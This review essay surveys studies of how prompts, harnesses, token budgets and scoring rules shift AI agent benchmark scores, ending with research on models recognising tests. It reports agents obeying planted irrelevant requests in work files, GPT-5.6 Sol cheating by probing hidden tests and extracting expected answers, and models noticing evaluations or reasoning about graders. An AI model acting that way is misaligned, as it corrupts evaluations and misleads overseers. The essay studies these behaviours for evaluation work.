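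The generated files lowered success by an average of 0.5 points on the popular repositories and 2 points on the lesser-known ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Running the agents cost 20% and 23% more with the generated files, and up to 19% more with the developers' files.

The files affected how the agents worked. Agents used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the higher cost. Many files contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took extra steps to look for the instruction file, although it was already in its prompt.

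Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. They deleted the other documentation from the lesser-known repositories and ran three of the agents again. The generated files now raised success by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.2 points for the same three agents when the documentation was in place. The earlier average of −2 is not a fair comparison because it includes Claude Code, which had lost 8 points with the generated files and was left out of the second average. Each agent's score has a standard error of about four points, so the result is only weak evidence for the explanation, though the explanation is plausible.

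A useful instruction can also change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, one repository's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about a quarter sooner. This comes from only a handful of tasks, and the study's author noticed the pattern after the fact. Correctness is harder to change because, in the same trial, each agent solved most tasks either every time or never, whatever the file contained. The tasks with mixed results were mostly different for Claude Code and Codex, so a benchmark chosen to suit one agent may have few tasks where a file could help or hurt another.

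Tests of these files also depend on the harness. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding systems, some harnesses add files from subfolders only when the agent opens something nearby. Two agents in the same repository may therefore receive different instructions, or receive them at different times.

### Removing guidance

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, includes an experiment in which the testers cut prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the job and what format to use. Human experts graded GPT-5's work and found it worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. Some of the decline may not reflect ability, because a model could lose marks for a reasonable guess if the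 graders still expected the original format.

Adding detail to the prompt can raise scores considerably. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench bug reports to include steps to reproduce the fault and a precise statement of what the software should do. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-30B rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The rewriting model could see the correct solution, and although it was told not to reveal it, it may have stressed the details that mattered. Some of the gain could also come from correcting a flaw in the test, since an agent can fix the fault and still fail if the hidden tests require an exact error message that the report doesn't give.

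In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only words that an agent should not need. The agents plan a household robot's movements in a simulator. A typical change shortens "Cook the tomato in the microwave, put it on the counter by the sink" to "Cook the tomato and place it by the sink". Three annotators had to agree that both versions described the same task and that the short one was unambiguous, which left 1,303 pairs.

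All six agents did worse with the shorter instructions, losing 8.0 points on average, but the losses were uneven enough to change the ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 43.5% to 28.4%, while its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell only from 35.4% to 29.9% and ended up ahead. With 1,303 tasks, this model-by-context interaction is unlikely to be chance.

Some of the missing words may have been necessary. Qu and colleagues also ran the experiment on a real robot arm, and success fell from 77.8% to 45.9% over 270 trials. In a separate demonstration, they shortened "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" to "put the earphones on the table", and success fell from five runs in ten to one in ten. The robot often picked up the wrong objects. If other objects in view could pass for the earphones, the colours identified which ones to take. In the simulator, one agent washed a cabbage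 at the faucet after the words "in the sink" were removed from its instruction. Qu and colleagues count this as a failure, but the outcome looked right and a person might have accepted it.

Qu and colleagues also recovered some of the lost performance without restoring any details. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a general reminder to focus on the target object and its final state, and to assume nothing beyond the instruction. Its success with the short instructions rose from 28.4% to about 35.5%, recovering nearly half of the 15-point drop, but its success with the original instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%. Agents returned empty plans more often when the instructions were short, and for GPT-4o this increase (8.6 points) was nearly as large as the fall in success (9.6 points). Part of the decline may therefore be an elicitation problem, in which agents gave up on tasks they could have done.

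Qu and colleagues also argue that larger models depend more on the extra wording. Within one family of models, the relative loss grew from 4.2% at 3 billion parameters to 10.9% at 32 billion and 34.7% at 72 billion. However, the smallest model completed only 1.9% of the tasks even with the full instructions, so its score had little room to fall, and excluding it leaves only two models to support the trend.

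### Moving a needed fact into the environment

A prompt can also omit something essential if the agent can find it while working. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) modified the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a command-line test. They cut each instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete the task from the instruction alone. They then put the missing information, alongside an irrelevant request, in a file or program output that agents usually see.

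In one task, the user asks the agent to recover missing data from a database. The agent can find a note explaining that a log file is corrupted and that there should be 11 records. The note is next to an unrelated request to save the version number of the operating system's kernel. A good agent would use the note and ignore the request.

All ten agents completed fewer tasks in this version, and their average success rate fell from 49.2% to 38.8%. The logs record how often the necessary note appeared in the agent's context, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from never seeing it. If an agent always fails without the note and otherwise does as well as before, its new score should equal its old score multiplied by the share of runs in which it saw the note.

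| Agent | Full instruction | Runs in which the note appeared | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 88% | 64% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 88% | 62% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 82% | 43% | 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 90% | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all ten | 49% | 84% | 42% | 39% |

Failing to see the note accounts for about three-quarters of the average drop, and nearly all of it for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This estimate assumes that agents missed notes equally often on easy and hard tasks, which may be wrong. It still agrees with the PharmaCo result, where the main loss also came from evidence the agent never saw. Mavali and colleagues did not report results for a version with the notes but without the irrelevant requests, so the remaining loss could come from distraction or from difficulty using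 the notes.

The irrelevant requests had a much clearer effect on behavior. GPT-5.5 carried out 73% of the ones it saw and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The agents usually finished the user's job as well. In the database task, GPT-5.5 treated the kernel request as another requirement, while Claude dismissed it because the user had not asked for it. The requests were designed to be harmless, but an agent that carries them out might also carry out a harmful one.

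Mavali and colleagues define task alignment as the rate at which agents succeed after seeing a note, multiplied by the rate at which they ignore the requests. GPT-5.5 scores 23% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 72%, even though GPT-5.5 completed more of the tasks. The score mixes capability with propensity, so a reader who saw only that number could easily mistake GPT-5.5 for the less capable agent.

The wording of a request also affected whether agents obeyed it. MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of requests with no connection to the task, 68% of those that matched the general workspace and 50% of those tailored to the task. In tests of two models, agents were 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to carry out a request when it appeared beside a useful note. An irrelevant sentence therefore distracts agents more in a plausible work document than in a block of random filler.

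### Turning a bare problem into a situation

The wording of a competition mathematics problem can be changed without changing its answer. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in two ways. One original problem asks how many ordered triples of positive whole numbers, each at most 3⁶, have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The first rewrite turns the numbers into the outputs of three components in an energy system. It gives 3⁶ and 3⁷ directly as 729 and 2,187, so the solver only has to recognise the underlying problem.

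The second rewrite is about three drones and doesn't state its limits directly. It says that the maximum number of steps is a power of 3, that 250 steps are allowed and that 2,000 are not. The solver has to work out that the limit is 729, then find the other power of 3 in a similar way. Because this adds reasoning as well as a story, a lower score on the second rewrite can't be attributed to context alone.

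Each year's AIME has 30 problems, and one problem is worth 3.3 points. The scores of four of the strongest models on the 2025 problems were:

| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Across two years of problems, 15 commercial models lost an average of 13 points on the plain stories and 20 points on the stories with hidden conditions, compared with the original problems. On the 2025 problems, Gemini scored above o3 on the originals but well below it on the stories with hidden conditions. On the 2024 problems, the two models tied on the originals and scored within about three points of each other on the plain stories, and Gemini scored ten points higher than o3 on the stories with hidden conditions. The reversal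 on the 2025 problems may therefore be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues also asked the models to write down the mathematical problem in each story. GPT-5 stated the problem correctly 81.4% of the time. When it did, it reached a correct solution 82.7% of the time, so it had trouble both recognising the problem and solving it.

The models might also have memorised the original problems, which are public, and lost that advantage when the wording changed. If this were the main cause, the older problems should show a larger drop, because they had been online for longer. In the published scores, the average drop on the plain story was smaller for the 2024 problems (about 12 points) than for the 2025 problems (about 14). This counts somewhat against memorisation, although some of the models may have seen both sets.

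A more awkward problem is that the rewritten versions may not all have the same answers as the originals. Three experts checked them, but the drone example contains a mistake. It says the number of steps must stay "below" the limit, which rules out 729 itself, whereas the original allows it. Taken literally, this changes the correct answer from 735 to 422, so a model that read the story carefully would be marked wrong. One faulty problem in 30 would explain only 3.3 points, but this mistake is in the example that Cao and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, and there may be others.

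### When more text helps

The simplest explanation for these mixed results is that added text helps when it supplies information the model would otherwise have to guess, and hurts when the model has to filter it out. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The fuller bug reports specified exactly what to build, and scores rose by 14 to 17 points. The AGENTS.md files mostly repeated what agents could find for themselves, and scores hardly changed.

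The bug-report experiment also allows a more direct check, because an instruction file should be less useful when the report already answers the agent's questions. Adding a generated file to the original reports changed GPT-5.2's score by −2.1 points and Qwen3-30B's by +2.1. With the fuller reports, the changes were −4.0 and −2.0. Both shifts are in the predicted direction, but they are only suggestive, since each comparison covers 300 tasks and could easily be off by a few points.

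Other results don't fit so well. Llama and Mistral had nothing to filter out when the filler was masked, but their scores still fell. The stories about energy systems and drones averaged only 133 and 176 words, most of which described the problem itself. The difficulty there came from translating the story into mathematics and had little to do with irrelevant text. *VAGUEBENCH* is the hardest result to explain. If its annotators were right that the missing words resolved no ambiguity, removing them should not have hurt the agents' performance. Either the annotators overlooked some ambiguities or the agents benefited from being told things they could have inferred. The wrong earphones support the first possibility, and the partial recovery after a general reminder supports the second.

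An agent can score well without filtering out irrelevant requests. GPT-5.5 obeyed most of those it saw and still completed more tasks than any other agent. Filtering too much lowered performance far more than filtering too little. Mavali and colleagues tried a defence called SIC, which removes suspicious instructions from whatever the agent reads. It cut the share of irrelevant requests that GPT-5.4 mini carried out from 65% to 3%. But it also deleted the notes the agent needed, and the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%.

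## Experiments that change the tools, the compute and the scoring

SIC ruined GPT-5.4 mini's results without changing the model or the task, because it controlled what the model read, as every harness does. A language model remembers nothing between requests, so each time the harness sends it the instructions, a list of tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with some text and usually a request to use a tool, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result, sometimes shortened, to the record and sends the longer record back. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

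A long record can exceed the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness can then drop the oldest entries, hide old tool results, replace earlier steps with a summary (compaction) or move material into storage. An agent with nine short files may finish before any of this happens. Searching hundreds of files makes the record longer, so the agent depends more on what the harness keeps.

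In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) compared two harnesses on the 75 tasks of LOCA-bench as the environment grew. A plain harness lost old material once the record was full, while their own harness, VISTA, let the model store material and retrieve it. In the smallest environments, with about 8,000 tokens, agents completed 84.0% of the tasks in the plain harness and 86.7% in VISTA. At 128,000 tokens, they completed 22.7% in the plain harness and 50.7% in VISTA. A test in only the smallest environments would have shown little difference between the harnesses. Necessary work and clutter grow together in LOCA-bench, so either could have widened the gap.

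### Letting an agent see its own memory

VISTA divides the record into labelled blocks. It also adds a status display that shows each block's size and age and how much room is left in the context window, but no new facts about the task. The model can archive a block, leaving a short summary in its place, and read the exact original later.

Xu and colleagues removed these features one at a time while keeping the model (Gemini 3 Flash) and the tasks the same. The full system completed 38 of the 75 tasks, compared with 27 without the archive and 28 without the status display. Rewording the instructions about archiving, or showing the same information in a different layout, made almost no difference.

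Agents without the display probably archived many small, useful blocks when one large, useless block would have freed the same space, which may be why the display helped. In the logs, agents with the display archived material less often (69 times, compared with 255 without it) but went back for it more often (105 times, compared with 57). Models also judge size badly from the text alone. When Xu and colleagues asked four models to estimate the length of their own record, the median errors ranged from 43% to 84%.

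The scores are less conclusive than the logs. If the runs were independent, the ten-task difference between 38 and 28 would have a standard error of about six tasks, though using the same tasks in each run should make the comparison somewhat more precise. Removing only the ability to read back archived material lowered the score by four tasks, which is weak support for the paper's argument that recovering it is essential. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, the same change lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 43.3%.

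Xu and colleagues also tested other ways of managing memory. GAIA, in the last column below, consists of much shorter general-assistant tasks.

| Harness or method | LOCA-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 22.7% | 61.2% |
| Hide old tool results | 28.0% | 61.8% |
| Agent compresses its own history | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| Archive automatically | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.7% | 73.9% |
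| VISTA | 50.7% | 73.3% |

The best and worst of these are 28 points apart on LOCA-bench and 13 on GAIA, which again suggests that the harness matters more when the record is long. Automatic archiving came second on LOCA-bench but did little better than the plain harness on GAIA, so a harness that suits one kind of work may not suit another. Xu and colleagues built VISTA and reproduced several of its rivals themselves, which may have favoured VISTA.

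### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, both published on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

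The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write notes to retain information. The adapter carries the model's private reasoning over from one request to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
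|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. On games solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, so its lead didn't come from extra compute.

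Retained reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction may explain much of that gain. In the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which is odd. Perhaps it did its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness preserved, but we can't confirm this from the scores.

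OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

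OpenAI and ARC Prize interpret the lower scores differently. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so it regards the standard harness as a handicap that real users don't face. ARC Prize wants to compare all models under identical conditions. It also believes that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chose to keep.

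OpenAI's interpretation is the stronger one on whether Astra can solve these games. The adapter supplied no rules or solutions, and the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. The 62.7% is still informative about the narrower ability to work from one's own notes, which would matter to a firm whose software treats memory the same way.

Mixing the two scores is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. News reports, including TNW's, compare that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

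A harness doesn't always need to keep a model's reasoning. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 long tasks and deleted up to 80% of the reasoning blocks after each step, choosing the most predictable ones. They kept the tool calls and their results. The average reward was about the same (0.718, compared with 0.699 with all the reasoning), and the agent used a quarter fewer input tokens.

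Deleting reasoning seems safer once its conclusion is recorded elsewhere. In their logs, agents later reworked or replanned something in 67.3% of cases where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, compared with 36.2% where the agent had already saved it in code, a file or another lasting record. This may help explain the large effect on ARC-AGI-3, because in the standard harness Astra lost whatever it worked out about a game but didn't put in its notes.

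### Small changes to the agent's routine

A harness can also change when an agent stops and who makes routine decisions. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then told the agent to continue and reminded it of the goal, but gave no advice about the task. The tools and code stayed the same.

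Rodionov tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two effort levels. The new instruction raised their ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points. It also raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths, but had no consistent effect on Terminal-Bench scores.

An agent that Rodionov had built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better, although it contained no extra rules or solutions. One difference was that a script, rather than the model, decided when to restart a game. Making only that change closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart, but it did not follow them reliably. The improved runs also used more tokens, so the experiments can't separate the effect of better habits from that of more thinking.

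Rodionov also gave agents seven practice labyrinths before the scored one. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort levels. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at the lower of its two effort levels and had small, mixed effects at the higher one. If this pattern holds up, the effect of practice depends on the model.

Rodionov describes a larger comparison called Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues combined five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of agent design. The results above therefore don't mean that the harness generally matters more than the model.

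### Limits on computing

Searching a rich environment uses tokens, so a fixed token limit leaves fewer for the task itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested whether the usual limits stop models too early. The team, based mainly at UK AISI, ran each of six models on all five benchmarks with the same harness. The harness compacted the history when it passed 130,000 tokens and let models submit new answers repeatedly.

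| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, were small partly because the limit less than doubled. The HealthBench result is more striking because a limit 625 times larger barely affected answers to medical questions. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

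These scores also depend on how the testers treated repeated answers. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Like pass@*k*, counting any correct submission is more appropriate for an attacker, who can often see whether a break-in worked, than for someone asking for medical advice, who usually can't check the answer.

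More effort may not help agents organise scattered information. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether they can arrange such information into a coherent hierarchy. GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high reasoning effort and scored 1.0 point lower (95% interval −3.0 to +0.7). Combining three runs by majority vote added only 0.5 points. Choosing the best of the three added 4.5 points, but this required the answer key, which a user would not have.

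UK AISI expresses the effect of compute partly as a time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours, however long the model takes. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time.

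In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased the best models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

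Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the choice of limit affected how fast AI appeared to be improving. Across models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change, because UK AISI had earlier said that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Unless it has since added longer tasks, the estimate is beyond the range the set can measure.

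### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

Even with the model, harness and budget fixed, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model put code into a trial submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

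METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they discard the cheating attempts and 70% if they count cheating as success. The horizon changed much more than this because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

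METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas METR (2026) had put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. METR still judged, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Each rule depends on an assumption about the model that METR can't check from the runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with solving a task it may only have found a way around. Cheating is a propensity, but it determines how much METR can learn about capability from these runs. METR also believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Rich environments could make this problem worse by giving a model more to exploit, though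 METR's three estimates don't test that.

### How UK AISI elicits capability

UK AISI's protocol begins with a baseline and a pilot study, so that testers can tell whether a later change helped. They then vary the prompts, the harness and the tools, such as a command line or internet access. They may also generate several answers and select the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another's work. Testers look for gross failures they can fix, and they report the changes that didn't help as well as those that did. Fine-tuning is another form of elicitation, and it matters most when a model may be hiding a skill.

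The protocol also links elicitation to the kind of attacker testers have in mind. An amateur may write poor prompts and have little money for computing, while a well-funded group could build an elaborate system with many agents. Testing the model with different levels of help can show which attackers would benefit from it.

If testers try dozens of configurations on the same tasks and report the best one, some of the improvement will be luck. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, refers to UK AISI's solution of splitting the tasks into three separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests exploring freely on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Testers shouldn't look at the final set while tuning.

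Under NAAIMES, testers should also record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. They should keep full logs of the runs, along with the model version, provider and code version. They should score all models by the same rules, but may use different prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. The document formally leaves agent tests to other guidance, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

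Splitting the tasks can leave too few to measure the final score precisely. A quarter of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks is about 22, and a success rate near 50% on 22 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than most gains from extra compute in the table above. NAAIMES acknowledges that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentages.

### The harness builder's contribution

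A sceptic could say that a heavily elicited score measures the skill of whoever built the harness. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The company is describing its own product, and the two scores may come from different games. But if the claim is even roughly right, the harness accounts for most of the gap between Opus 5's official score and Astra's 99.9%.

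The objection is strongest when the harness does part of what the test is supposed to measure. A script that controls when a game restarts does a small part of playing it. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own maze solvers. The people in the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize similarly treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

This objection is weaker for a general harness. VISTA contained no knowledge of the tasks, and it improved the scores of all four models that Xu and colleagues tested. When models share a harness, the harness alone can't explain a difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple harness, and the newer models solved more tasks. The researchers kept their methods simple on purpose, so their results are a lower bound on what elicitation could achieve.

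More elaborate harnesses don't always score higher, either. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry whose best run used a setting that turned off all of its extra components. The entrant had also found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores, which is a good reason to keep some tasks out of tuning.

Testing on separate tasks doesn't make a comparison fair if one model has had months of tuning and another has had none. A buyer can largely avoid this problem by using its own harness for every test, but an official assessing the risk of an attack has to decide how good the attacker might be at building a harness.

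## Experiments on whether the model recognises a test

Even the best harness brings out what a model can do only if the model tries, and recognising a test might change how hard it tries. Recognition can bias a capability score only if the setting contains cues that it is a test, the model notices them, it then forms some idea of what the testers are measuring or rewarding, and it changes its effort or its answer because of that idea. Researchers have studied whether models notice tests far more than whether they then change their effort.

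Recognising a test biases a score only if the model then thinks about the purpose of the score and changes its answer as a result. In an invented example, a model recognises a test in 80% of runs, thinks about the purpose of the score in 25% of those, and changes its answer in 10% of the runs where it thinks about the purpose. Recognition then changes the answer in 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 2%, of all runs, so it can move the score by at most two percentage points. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't by itself mean that a score is wrong.

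### How well models tell tests from real use

In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise a test. They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The best result was an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

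Li and colleagues ran a similar exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did best in its family. Choosing the wording of the question to suit each model raised its AUROC by up to 0.08, so earlier studies with fixed questions may have underestimated some models. In one comparison, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

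Part of the remaining success may come from the type of task. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent transcripts. Labelling every chat a test and every agent transcript real would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.60.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the task from that of its surroundings. They took records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise what each person had asked for. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation, where another model played the user and invented the results of every tool call. When shown a real session and a simulated one, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models did recognise simulations in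 which the task was safety research that they could sabotage. With ordinary coding tasks, then, little in the simulated environment revealed the test, and the main cue was the unusual safety research task.

The cues models mention seem to change with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their decisions. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format, such as multiple-choice options, or details that looked made up, such as placeholder names. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%. Most of the other reasons involved remembering a published benchmark or working out why someone would ask the question.

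A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured which words affected the classification in two of the models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger, which fits the same pattern. If the pattern continues in much larger models, removing the multiple-choice format won't be enough to disguise a test. A well-known benchmark may be recognisable no matter how realistic its files are.

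### Noticing without mentioning it

Testers often look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says that the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the model's training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator did not question the model's capability scores.

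If a model doesn't say it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models using a linear probe, a simple formula that reads one feature from a model's activations. They built the probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was addressing a user or an evaluator. At its best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts contained no sign that it thought it was being tested.

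The probe's reading also barely predicted which responses would contain a remark about testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. Low correlations are partly unavoidable when nearly every response scores zero. But strengthening the signal inside the model did produce more of these remarks, so the two are connected.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using six measures of test recognition in open models. The measures were barely correlated, so a model can rank high on one and low on another. A single score for evaluation awareness is therefore a poor basis for correcting a benchmark result.

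### Metagaming

A model can reason about grading or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario it has been given, without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI calls this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), part of its work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge your character doesn't have. For example, a coding agent might reason about what hidden tests will run after it submits its work. It may be wrong about those tests, and it may use "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

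OpenAI studied a stage of its o3 model's training that rewarded success on difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the rate at which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, which examine conduct, but stayed at zero in capability tests, which consisted of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain this, because metagaming also rose in a setting where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

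The zero suggests that o3 did not mistake engineering problems for tests of its honesty. The rise in metagaming is harder to interpret. An agent that expects hidden tests may legitimately raise its score by checking unusual inputs and writing better code. It may also look for the grader and exploit it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tasks. OpenAI reported how often the model reasoned this way in capability tests, but not whether those runs scored higher or lower than the others.

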